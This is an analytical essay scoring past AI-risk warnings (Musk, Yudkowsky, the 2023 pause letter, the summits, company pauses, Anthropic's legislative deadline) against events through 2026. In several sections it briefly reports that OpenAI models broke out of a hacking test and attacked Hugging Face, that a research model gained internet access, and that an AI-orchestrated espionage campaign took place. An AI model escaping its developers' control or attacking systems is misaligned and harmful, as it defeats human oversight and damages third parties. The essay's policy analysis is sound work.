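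Some readers preferred a looser reading that included narrow AI. One said the prediction would come true if bots wiped out 10% of jobs and caused massive unrest, if AI helped black-market chemists invent drugs faster than regulators could cope, or if programs beat the tests that websites use to keep bots out and so ruined anonymous communication. None of this had happened on that scale by 2024 either. The person who started the discussion used a lower threshold, with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 at the bottom end of possible disasters. If a single death is enough, the prediction came true in March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

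| What counts as "seriously dangerous" | By November 2019 | By November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A general AI that threatens people on a large scale | No | No |
| Damage to a whole society from any AI | No | No |
| A death caused by any AI | Yes | Yes |

If the flash crash counts as the danger Musk warned of, that danger had already occurred four years before he wrote. A warning that is true in that sense gives nobody a reason to hurry, so the strict reading is the fair one. On that reading, his comment was a false alarm for the period he stated.

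Musk was closer to right about the kind of danger than about the date. One commenter with a background in AI had replied that nothing from DeepMind would "escape onto the internet" any time soon. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had broken out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that observers called it the first real-world case of AI escaping its developers' control. The disclosure came twenty months after the latest date Musk had given, and the immediate damage was limited.

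### The warning to the governors

On 15 July 2017 Musk told US state governors that a government usually sets up a regulatory agency only after bad things have happened, the public has protested and many years have passed, while companies resist. He said this had been tolerable with cars, aircraft and drugs because they could not endanger civilisation as a whole. With AI, he warned, "by the time we are reactive with AI regulation, it's too late" (Morris 2017, *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*).

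He also explained why companies wouldn't slow down by themselves. In the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*, he said that a company without AI would fear that a competitor would "crush" it, and that shareholders would ask why it wasn't going faster. He argued that only a regulator could make every company pause at once. Musk had firsthand experience of the race, having co-founded OpenAI in 2015.

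This is the lead-time argument applied to governments instead of researchers. It gives no date to score. Its weakness is that it assumes the first serious accident will also be the last. If smaller accidents come first, a government can respond to them and still act before the worst one.

The Hugging Face attack was a smaller accident, and it gives some idea of how quickly politicians react. By 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House of Representatives had unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. That is faster than Musk's pattern suggests, although the years he complained about come after a bill is announced. His pessimism about reaction was too sweeping for this accident, which left Congress free to legislate, but it may still be right about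 a worse one.

### No fire alarm

Musk had told the governors that people wouldn't know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street. Three months later, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that even strong signs of danger would not get people to agree that it was time to act.

The essay starts from a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke filled the room. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time. Only 10% did when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Five of the eight groups of three real students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky concluded that people look to one another to see whether there is an emergency, while everyone tries to look calm. Smoke under a door is better evidence of fire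 than an alarm, but an alarm works because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it too, so nobody looks foolish by leaving.

Some AI researchers thought that safety work should wait until AGI was nearer. Yudkowsky argued, for several reasons, that they would never get a clear signal to start.

- Even the people closest to an invention misjudge it. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he was running one.
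- The most advanced project determines the date, and most experts are not on it.
- Researchers judge the distance by how hard their work feels with today's tools, but better tools keep making last year's hard problems easy, and the researchers move on to new hard ones.
- Few have a real model of progress. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous researchers, most of whom thought AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive feat that AI would certainly not manage within two years. After a silence, two of them made tentative suggestions.

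So the evidence would stay open to dispute until an AGI was running, and people who were putting off the work would keep doing so. In a later reply, Grace (2021) restated the central claim as a prediction that no future development would make alarm about AGI "socially acceptable instead of embarrassing".

Some of the evidence in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is weak. Wright and Fermi are hand-picked examples of inventions that came sooner than insiders expected, whereas every failed prediction in Armstrong and Sotala's database had expected AI too soon. The essay also cites a survey in which one group of AI researchers estimated 121 years until all occupations were automated, while another estimated 44 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Yudkowsky thought the gap showed that respondents were saying what sounded respectable.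 Readers pointed out that the first group had already answered questions about a series of individual occupations, which probably pushed its final answer later. Another reader noted that people obey fire alarms partly because schools drill them to, so perhaps people could agree on a signal in advance and practise responding to it.

If no sign will ever show that AGI is close, the advice to start now was equally good in 1960. The argument supports keeping some safety research going at all times, but we can't use it to judge whether this year is an emergency.

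### ChatGPT and the summer of 2026

Yudkowsky made checkable predictions. He expected that no sign of approaching AGI would convince everyone, and that people would still disagree in the last years before it arrived. If a general panic did break out, he wrote, it would be a coincidence, based on terrible reasoning and focused on fairly trivial dangers.

ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was the first serious test of Yudkowsky's claim that there would be no fire alarm. One supposed alarm in his essay was an AI that seemed smart in conversation, and now millions of people were talking to one. The public took about four months to go from "wow" to "whoa", according to Deseret News' *Why putting the brakes on AI is the right thing to do*, and by then tens of thousands had signed an open letter asking for a pause. Some people decided that this was the fire alarm and that Yudkowsky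 had been wrong.

It did not bring agreement, though. In *Should GPT exist?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described how, in early 2023, some people were angry that others overrated a "glorified autocomplete", while others were angry that nobody feared it enough. When Yudkowsky called in *Time* magazine for a complete shutdown of large AI training, the newsletter post *Thoughts on a Crazy Week in AI News* treated his article as adding to the hype. Many people could see the warning signs and still argue about them, much as Yudkowsky had predicted. But worrying about AI in public had become far less embarrassing than it was in 2017, which he had not expected.

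The events of 2026 were a harder test for him. After the Hugging Face attack, many people called it a "warning shot" but drew different lessons from it. Nate Soares, who co-wrote a book with Yudkowsky on extinction by AI, wanted the world to stop making the models smarter. The head of an AI governance company wanted more rigorous testing before release. Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) quoted both in *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*.

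The panic came in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the danger. Earlier resignations for such reasons had drawn little attention. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, argued that the Hugging Face attack and that year's breakthroughs had since made the public more receptive to such warnings. On this account, Yudkowsky was right that something fairly arbitrary would set off the panic, but wrong that the panic would have nothing to do with real progress. He was also wrong about its subject, because the public panic was about human extinction.

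The heads of the companies then changed their public position. In mid-September Amodei, who in 2011 had doubted the whole picture of the bomb, called on the industry to slow its progress. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the call (Millar, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, 2026). Senators of both parties were demanding information from OpenAI (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). These events make Grace's version of the claim, that alarm would stay embarrassing, hard to defend.

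The stricter version, that no sign would settle the matter for everyone, has held up. Hall (2026), in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, found security specialists arguing that the same incidents called for tighter oversight, not panic. But unanimity is a very high standard that even a real fire alarm need not meet, and governments regularly act without it.

It is still unclear whether waiting for such a sign means acting too late. Someone who read the essay in October 2017 and decided to wait for a clear signal would have lost about five years if they took ChatGPT as the signal, and almost nine if they took the Hugging Face attack. The delay was fatal only if the safety work takes longer than the time that remains, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

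## The 2023 pause letter and the Bletchley summit

By 2022 Yudkowsky had concluded that researchers would almost certainly not finish the safety work in time. On 1 April that year he published a post announcing that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". Because it was April Fools' Day, readers argued about how much of the post was a joke. The title was a joke, since MIRI had adopted no such strategy, but Yudkowsky was serious about the pessimism.

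*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to the post, summarises his argument in three steps: humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work; the right thing to do is to maximise the log odds of survival; and the way to do that is to think of the work as dying with dignity.

If the chance of survival is p, the log odds are

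log₂(p / (1 − p)),

and each extra bit doubles the odds. One bit takes a 50% chance to about 67%, or a chance of one in a million to about two in a million, and Yudkowsky counted both as the same amount of dignity. In the passage that Secular Solstice's *Pascal Cuts Both Ways* quotes, he wrote that a project could earn a bit by doubling humanity's chances from "approximately 0% to still approximately 0%". This gives people who see almost no hope a reason to keep working carefully without pretending that things look better. It is a poor guide for anyone who is unsure how bad things are. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that survival is really a coin toss should mostly work on that case, because a bit is worth nearly 17 percentage points there and one in a million in the other.

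The reply accepted the first two steps for the sake of argument but called the third depressing. It preferred a phrase from card games, "play to your outs", which means working out which cards could still save a losing game and playing as if one of them will come.

Yudkowsky gave no date, so the post can't be called premature. Two years later, MIRI (2024) said in its April newsletter that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI for a very long time. It made public communication and policy its top priority, although in 2010 it had expected little from treaties. A warning can be right that little time remains to solve alignment and still underrate the chance of government action.

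### What the pause letter asked for

The best-known appeals of 2023 assumed that people still had time if they acted soon. The first was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks. It was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The letter called on all AI labs to immediately pause the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange it quickly, the letter called on governments to impose a moratorium.

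The letter proposed that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules, which outside auditors would enforce. It also listed measures for governments, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm. OpenAI had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and the letter's response was "That point is now."

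In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the staff wrote that the government measures would "undoubtedly" take longer than six months, and that they mainly hoped the racing companies would use the time to coordinate. They suggested measuring a system's power by the amount of computation used to train it, so that a pause could apply above some threshold. They also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. They cited the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent, where biologists who had halted certain experiments on recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

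By the end of March the signatories included more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors. The Decoder named Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, three DeepMind employees, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the text. Pranksters added some false names after the letter leaked before its planned release, and the institute tightened its checks. The letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

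Many of the signatories did not expect a pause, or even want one. Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec questioned 37 of them, mostly experts, for Communications of the ACM, a computer science magazine. Many had neither anticipated nor advocated a pause, and human extinction was not their main worry. All 37 did agree that companies were developing and releasing advanced AI at an inappropriate and potentially very dangerous speed. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down. Others wanted to hurry regulators, who usually respond slowly, or to correct what the public believed about AI. (Struckman and Kupiec give the total as over 50,000 signatures, but the institute, which collected them, is the better source.)

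The study covered only 37 of the letter's 31,810 signatories, and those who agree to an interview may differ from those who don't. Still, it suggests that many signatories would not have considered the letter a failure if no pause followed.

### Scoring the letter

The labs did not pause. A year later, Aguirre (2024), the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* that if anything they had sped up. He counted three political gains from that year: President Biden's executive order requiring developers to share safety test results, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley summit, and the European Union's AI Act. He called the 2023 letter's proposals "more urgent than ever" and asked lawmakers to act "before it is too late".

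The people the letter addressed missed its deadline, if "immediately" counts as one. Whether they could still act afterwards depends on which option for action the person checking the claim wrote down beforehand.

- If the option was to stop before anyone built a system stronger than GPT-4, it closed within about a year, because by spring 2024 several companies had done so. Nobody can undo that by pausing now.
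- If it was to stop training the most capable models for a while, it stayed open. Two companies did so in 2026.
- If it was a verified pause by every important developer, nobody has ever shown that it was available.

The Internet Governance Project, a group of researchers on internet policy, argues that a moratorium was never possible because every government and every firm in the computer industry would have to comply. The United States, China, Russia and others would not trust one another enough to stop, and would not let rivals inspect their software and hardware. Nobody could force a large country to keep its promise. If this is right, the letter was not premature, because a moratorium would have been just as impossible in any other month as it was in March 2023.

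The argument has held up so far in that no such pause has happened. But it also implies that rivals will never agree to inspections, and they sometimes have. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile bases under a 1987 treaty. Training runs may be harder to inspect than missiles, and it is still unclear whether anyone can build the tools to do it.

The same researchers make a weaker argument when they point out that three years after the letter "humans are still around" and that unemployment was only 4.3% in mid-2026. The letter asked whether society should "risk loss of control of our civilization". It did not predict that people would be extinct or jobless within three years, and a risk can be real without coming true that soon. If the chance of a catastrophe had been 10% a year, people would still have had a 73% chance of getting through three years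 unharmed. The three years do show that nobody needed to stop at GPT-4 to avoid a disaster before 2026, and that anyone who believed in March 2023 that the next generation of models would be catastrophic was wrong.

In June 2026, the researchers also wrote that most "AI doomers" had stopped predicting extinction and now predicted mass unemployment. In September, as described above, public fear of extinction reached its highest point yet.

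### Narrowing windows, months and the last human election

The phrase "last chance" does not appear in the letter, the institute's answers to questions about it, or the Bletchley Declaration, although the governments that signed the declaration said it was "a unique moment to act". Aguirre's "before it is too late" comes closest, but he gave no date. Other prominent speakers in 2023 came closer to giving one.

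On 13 September Ursula von der Leyen (2023), the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that AI was moving faster than even its developers had anticipated. "So we have a narrowing window of opportunity to guide this technology responsibly," she said. She wanted the Parliament and the member states to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. She also proposed a global scientific panel like the one on climate, and minimum global standards for the safe and ethical use of AI.

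She didn't say when the window would close or what would close it, so her statement belongs in neither tally. Her requests are easier to check. The Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, and the United Nations set up a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but there are still no minimum global standards. Europe could act on the first request mainly because the Commission had proposed the law two years before she spoke, which supports the argument that governments should start early.

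In April 2023 Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader in the US Senate, said he would refine his proposal for AI rules "in the coming weeks", according to Fox News. At an event on 21 June, he refused to set "an artificial deadline" for legislation, but said that "months would be the proper timeline", rather than days, weeks or years, according to a transcript from CSIS (2023), a Washington think tank. On 13 September he held the first of several closed forums with experts and repeated that legislation shouldn't take years. He also warned that going too fast, as he thought the European Union had done, could "ruin things". Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, said that Congress could finish a law within the next year, Axios (2023) reported.

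Congress missed all of these dates. The forums led to a policy "roadmap" in May 2024, but in December 2026, 41 months after Schumer spoke of acting in "months", Congress had bills but no comprehensive AI law, though it can still pass one. Schumer was making a promise more than a warning, but he did give a reason to hurry. He said that by the time Congress acted through its ordinary hearings, "AI will have evolved into something new." He was right, and his new procedure didn't produce a law before that happened either.

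Schumer also gave a more specific reason, that AI might "totally discredit our elections as early as next year" by flooding voters with convincing fake footage of candidates. Sanders (2024) reviewed that year's elections, in which 3.7 billion people in 72 countries could vote, under the heading "The apocalypse that wasn't". Campaigns and their opponents used AI in many ways, some of them harmful, but fake footage did not overwhelm the vote. Schumer had said only that this could happen, but as a reason for acting before November 2024, it was a false alarm.

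Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology to warn about the effects of social media, said in talks in spring 2023 that "2024 will be the last human election", after which "whoever has the greater compute power will win". The Connector's *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right*, a hostile review, records their argument that laws, religions and friendships all depend on language, and that machines could now write persuasively. They reasoned that a campaign could have an AI write its messages, test variants on the whole population, and run bots that befriend lonely voters over several years to change their opinions.

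The claim that 2024 would be the last human election is still open. The elections of 2024 went fairly well, but that doesn't refute the claim, which implies that the first inhuman presidential election would be in November 2028. The bots in Harris and Raskin's example also needed "the next six years" to build their relationships, which takes the story to 2029. The claim will be hard to judge even in 2028, because the campaign with more computing power will probably have more money too, and one result won't be enough to separate the two causes. The reviewer's main complaint was that Harris and Raskin credited tools with power that belongs to governments and corporations. That is a fair objection to "whoever has the greater compute power will win", which assumes that little else in an election matters.

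### What the summits produced

The British government held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023.

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the non-binding Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and promised to work together to understand the risks and to meet again.

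Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body with technical staff who can test models. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should be able to test new models before and after release. The agreement was voluntary, and the companies were slow to act on it. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model.

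The governments met again in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, one of them Chinese, promised to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. This was the closest any summit came to the pause letter, because it committed companies to stopping under certain conditions, though each company would choose its own conditions.

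The emphasis changed in February 2025 in Paris, where the French hosts called the meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much of it to investment and the public benefits of AI. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About sixty countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name in June. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the hosts focused on economic development and access to AI for poorer countries.

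### Lost opportunity or first opening

Only one of Aguirre's three gains, the AI Act, has the force of law. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The declaration still stands but commits nobody to anything.

This supports the view that 2023 was a lost opportunity. For a few months, the public was newly alarmed, the American and Chinese governments had signed the same text about catastrophic harm, and no company had a model much stronger than GPT-4. Governments responded with a declaration and some testing. By 2025 the political mood had changed, as anyone who argued in 2023 that the political opportunity would be brief might have predicted.

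The mood then changed back. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed that July by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI. The signatories wrote that the companies might be close to automating AI research, that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow down together. Their request was milder than the 2023 letter's because they did not ask for a pause, but it came from inside the companies. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, signed the statement and wrote that dealing with the power of future AI would "require unprecedented measures".

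In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and within a day the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon's 'Blip 3.0'*). The head of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. In 2023 the companies had ignored a similar request from outsiders.

Political windows can therefore reopen, and 2023 now looks more like the first of several openings than the last chance. But the second opening was less favorable than the first. Far more capable models were already in use, and there was less goodwill between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. China called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. The second opening also followed an attack by escaped AI models, so a third may not come without another accident.

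### The company pauses of 2026

Anthropic revived the idea of a pause in a statement on 4 June 2026. In the passages that the Internet Governance Project quotes, the company wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. It was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves, but it did not offer to stop its own development. It wrote that without a way to coordinate, companies and governments would have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive pressure. Its critics replied that everyone already knew what was needed, and that the hard part was getting rival states to commit to it.

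Within four months, OpenAI unilaterally halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company described the halt in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial"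 because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | OpenAI, September 2026 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops | All key actors | One company | One company |
| What stops | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Training and evaluating its most capable models | Pretraining its next model |
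| For how long | At least six months | Eleven days | At least six weeks |
| Why | To write shared safety rules | A model had reached the internet | To improve security and alignment |

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gave an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, of how much six weeks without pretraining at Anthropic delays dangerous capabilities. The group's model gives a median delay of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The delay is short mainly because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods with the models they already have, and the training run that starts in January can use whatever they have learned by then.

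Amodei announced a second measure that may do more. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also tested the longer wait that Amodei wants the law to require of every company, and found that even 60 days would gain only about four months, because AI researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had argued that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the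 risk, but by these estimates his proposals would gain much less time than that.

Gould and Bostock used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates do not independently confirm each other. Lifland also stresses that the medians come from very wide ranges. A short stop in pretraining does seem to gain much less time than it lasts, but the exact number of days seems unreliable.

A pause can do more than postpone capabilities. In the formula A − L, the delay moves the arrival date A by two or three days, but the company can also shorten L, the time the safety work takes. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post pointed out that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If six weeks are enough to secure a model's weights before a thief can reach them, the delay was worthwhile even if dangerous AI arrives in the same week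 as before. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether six weeks are enough.

The critics think the approach is too timid. The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September essay to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and proposing to slow to 50. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. Lifland wants companies to pause their research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown, and to resume only if China refuses. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead.

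Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. His disagreement with Lifland is mostly about the last point. Slowing down inside one country might be enough if the remaining safety work takes a year or two, but only an agreement with China could provide the time if it takes many years. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute could present six months as a beginning and leave that question for later. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's delay lasts until January 2027 at the earliest, and that Amodei has said the company will extend it if necessary.

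## Anthropic's eighteen months to legislate, October 2024 to April 2026

On 31 October 2024, Anthropic issued a statement asking governments to act quickly on AI, two years before its CEO, Dario Amodei, asked AI companies to slow down. The statement is probably the clearest political-opportunity claim with a deadline. It came a month after the most ambitious attempt to regulate frontier AI in the United States failed in California.

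### The veto of SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test whether such a model could cause critical harm, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon, and take precautions against it. Developers who failed to take "reasonable care" could have been liable for the damage. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he pointed out that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

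The bill's backers were bitter about the veto, but they did not call the bill the last opportunity. Three responded in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Teri Olle, whose organisation co-sponsored the bill, said the veto forfeited "our country's most promising opportunity" to put guardrails on AI. Nathan Calvin, who worked for another co-sponsor, said "we're just getting started." Wiener, the bill's author, promised to try again the next year "while we still have an opportunity to act before a catastrophe occurs", implying that the opportunity would end but giving no date. In his *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024), Aguirre simply asked for laws at every level of government.

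Transformer's newsletter article *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* came closer to a last-chance claim. It called the bill "the only viable path to AI regulation in the near term" because Republicans would block anything in Congress. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower AI safety law by the same senator, so the claim was premature for the states, but it was right about Congress, which had still passed no such law by December 2026. The article also doubted Newsom's suggestion that he wanted a broader bill, and the one he signed did require less of companies than the one he had vetoed.

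### Why eighteen months

Anthropic's case for urgency rested on how fast models were improving. On SWE-bench, a test made of real programming problems, Anthropic cited scores of 1.96% in October 2023, 13.5% in March 2024 and 49% in October 2024. On the hardest section of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the best score rose from 38.8% to 77.3% in ten months, while human experts scored 81.2%. (The SWE-bench figures exaggerate the trend somewhat, because the last one comes from a cleaned-up version of the test without the faulty problems.)

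A model that programs well can also help people break into computers, and one that knows enough biology might help someone make a weapon. Anthropic's testers had found that models could already help with many hacking tasks. Its evidence on weapons was weaker, and it admitted that models still gave only a little more help than ordinary software and internet searches, though it said the difference was growing quickly.

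About a year earlier, Anthropic had warned that frontier models might pose real cyber and biological risks within two to three years, or between about autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. It never explained why it gave governments eighteen months, but the deadline, the end of April 2026, falls in the middle of that range. If Anthropic based the deadline on its earlier warning, the deadline depended on a prediction of when the risks would arrive as well as on politics.

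The company already had a model for the law it wanted. Since September 2023 it had followed a Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of promises to add stronger safeguards as its models reached more dangerous capabilities. Other developers had similar plans, but outsiders had no way to verify that any company was keeping to its own. Anthropic asked governments for three things:

- **Transparency.** Companies should have to publish their safety policies, and a risk evaluation for each new generation of models. Someone should be able to check that what they publish is true.
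- **Incentives for better practices.** Since a company could satisfy a transparency law by publishing a very weak policy, the law should also reward policies that work. Anthropic was unsure how.
- **Simplicity and focus.** The rules should be easy to understand and should not burden companies with anything unrelated to the risks.

It preferred a federal law but doubted that Congress would be fast enough, so it wanted the states as a backstop.

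Anthropic had an obvious interest in the law it asked for, which was modelled on its own policy and would have required more changes from its competitors. But its requests were modest, and it did not ask for anyone to have the power to stop a dangerous model.

### What was law when the time ran out

By 30 April 2026 the main laws on frontier models were these:

| Law | Adopted | In force | Main duties for developers |
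|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | 2024 | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Document every model; for the most capable, also test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and prevent theft |
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports; report critical safety incidents to the state; protect whistleblowers |
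| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025, amended 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols; report safety incidents within 72 hours |

The EU had adopted the AI Act before Anthropic published its warning, so the Act can't be credited to the warning. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic supported, later set out how companies could comply with the Act.

Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first American state law specifically on frontier AI safety. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that it would be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers. SB 53 kept SB 1047's whistleblower protections and its plan for a public computing cluster, but not its liability for harm.

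New York's law was similarly cut back. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed was narrower and less punitive than the one legislators had passed in June 2025, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the March amendments brought the law closer to California's. The amendments also gave rule-making power to a new state office, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul signed them five weeks before Anthropic's deadline, but no company had to obey the law until eight months after the deadline.

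Congress had passed nothing comparable, and some of its members had spent 2025 trying to stop the states. They first put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Congress then declined to put a similar ban into the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and several other agencies to act against state AI laws, as Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues reported in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025). Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) treats the order as a continuation of the two failed attempts in Congress. A president can't repeal a state law by decree, so the agencies would have to sue the states or pressure them in other ways. Hochul signed the RAISE Act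 the same month.

Here is how each of Anthropic's requests had fared by the deadline:

| Request | Position on 30 April 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Companies must publish safety policies | In force in California | Met |
| Companies must publish risk evaluations of new models | In force in California | Met |
| Someone checks what they publish | California protected whistleblowers but required no outside audit | Partly met |
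| Incentives for policies that work | The EU required companies to reduce serious risks; California mostly held them to plans they wrote themselves | Partly met |
| Simple, focused rules | Both state laws were narrow, but companies faced three overlapping sets of rules | Partly met |
| A federal law in the United States, if possible | None | Missed |

The marks for publishing are generous, since one state had acted and Anthropic had addressed governments in general. But most of the leading American developers are based in California or do business there, so a single state law reaches nearly all of them, and the backstop worked roughly as Anthropic had hoped.

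### The danger came on time

The prediction that cyber risks were near held up well. In late 2025 Anthropic disrupted what it calls the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber-espionage campaign. In 2026 its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems, web browsers and open-source software. The same ability that helps people repair software could help attackers break into it.

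Both pieces of evidence come from the company that made the prediction and sells the model, so a sceptic might want evidence from elsewhere. The Trump administration, which opposed strict AI rules, took the capabilities seriously enough to issue an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease et al., 2026) connects the order to reports that frontier models could find and exploit security flaws on a large scale. The attack on Hugging Face in July involved OpenAI's models, not Anthropic's.

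The biological half of the prediction is less certain. In June 2026 Amodei still wrote that biological risks "may soon follow", so he evidently did not think they had arrived in the same way. Nobody has publicly shown that an AI helped cause a biological attack, but Anthropic had said only that models "might pose real risks", which is hard to prove wrong.

Anthropic's cyber prediction still did better than Yudkowsky's prediction about nanotechnology or Musk's five-to-ten-year forecast. Anthropic was looking only two or three years ahead, in a field where it could measure progress every few months. It also predicted a specific kind of misuse rather than the arrival of a new sort of mind. This is a reason to give short-term forecasts based on measured trends more credit than the older warnings, at least for the capabilities someone has measured.

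### "Not enough"

Five or six weeks after the deadline, the company's chief executive declared the laws it had asked for inadequate. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, described transparency rules, limits on chip exports and the collection of economic data as steps that kept options open for later. "These are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible," he wrote. He now wanted the United States to treat frontier models somewhat as it treats aircraft, with these rules:

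- A qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse.
- The government could block a model if the tests showed unacceptable risks, with safeguards against political favouritism.
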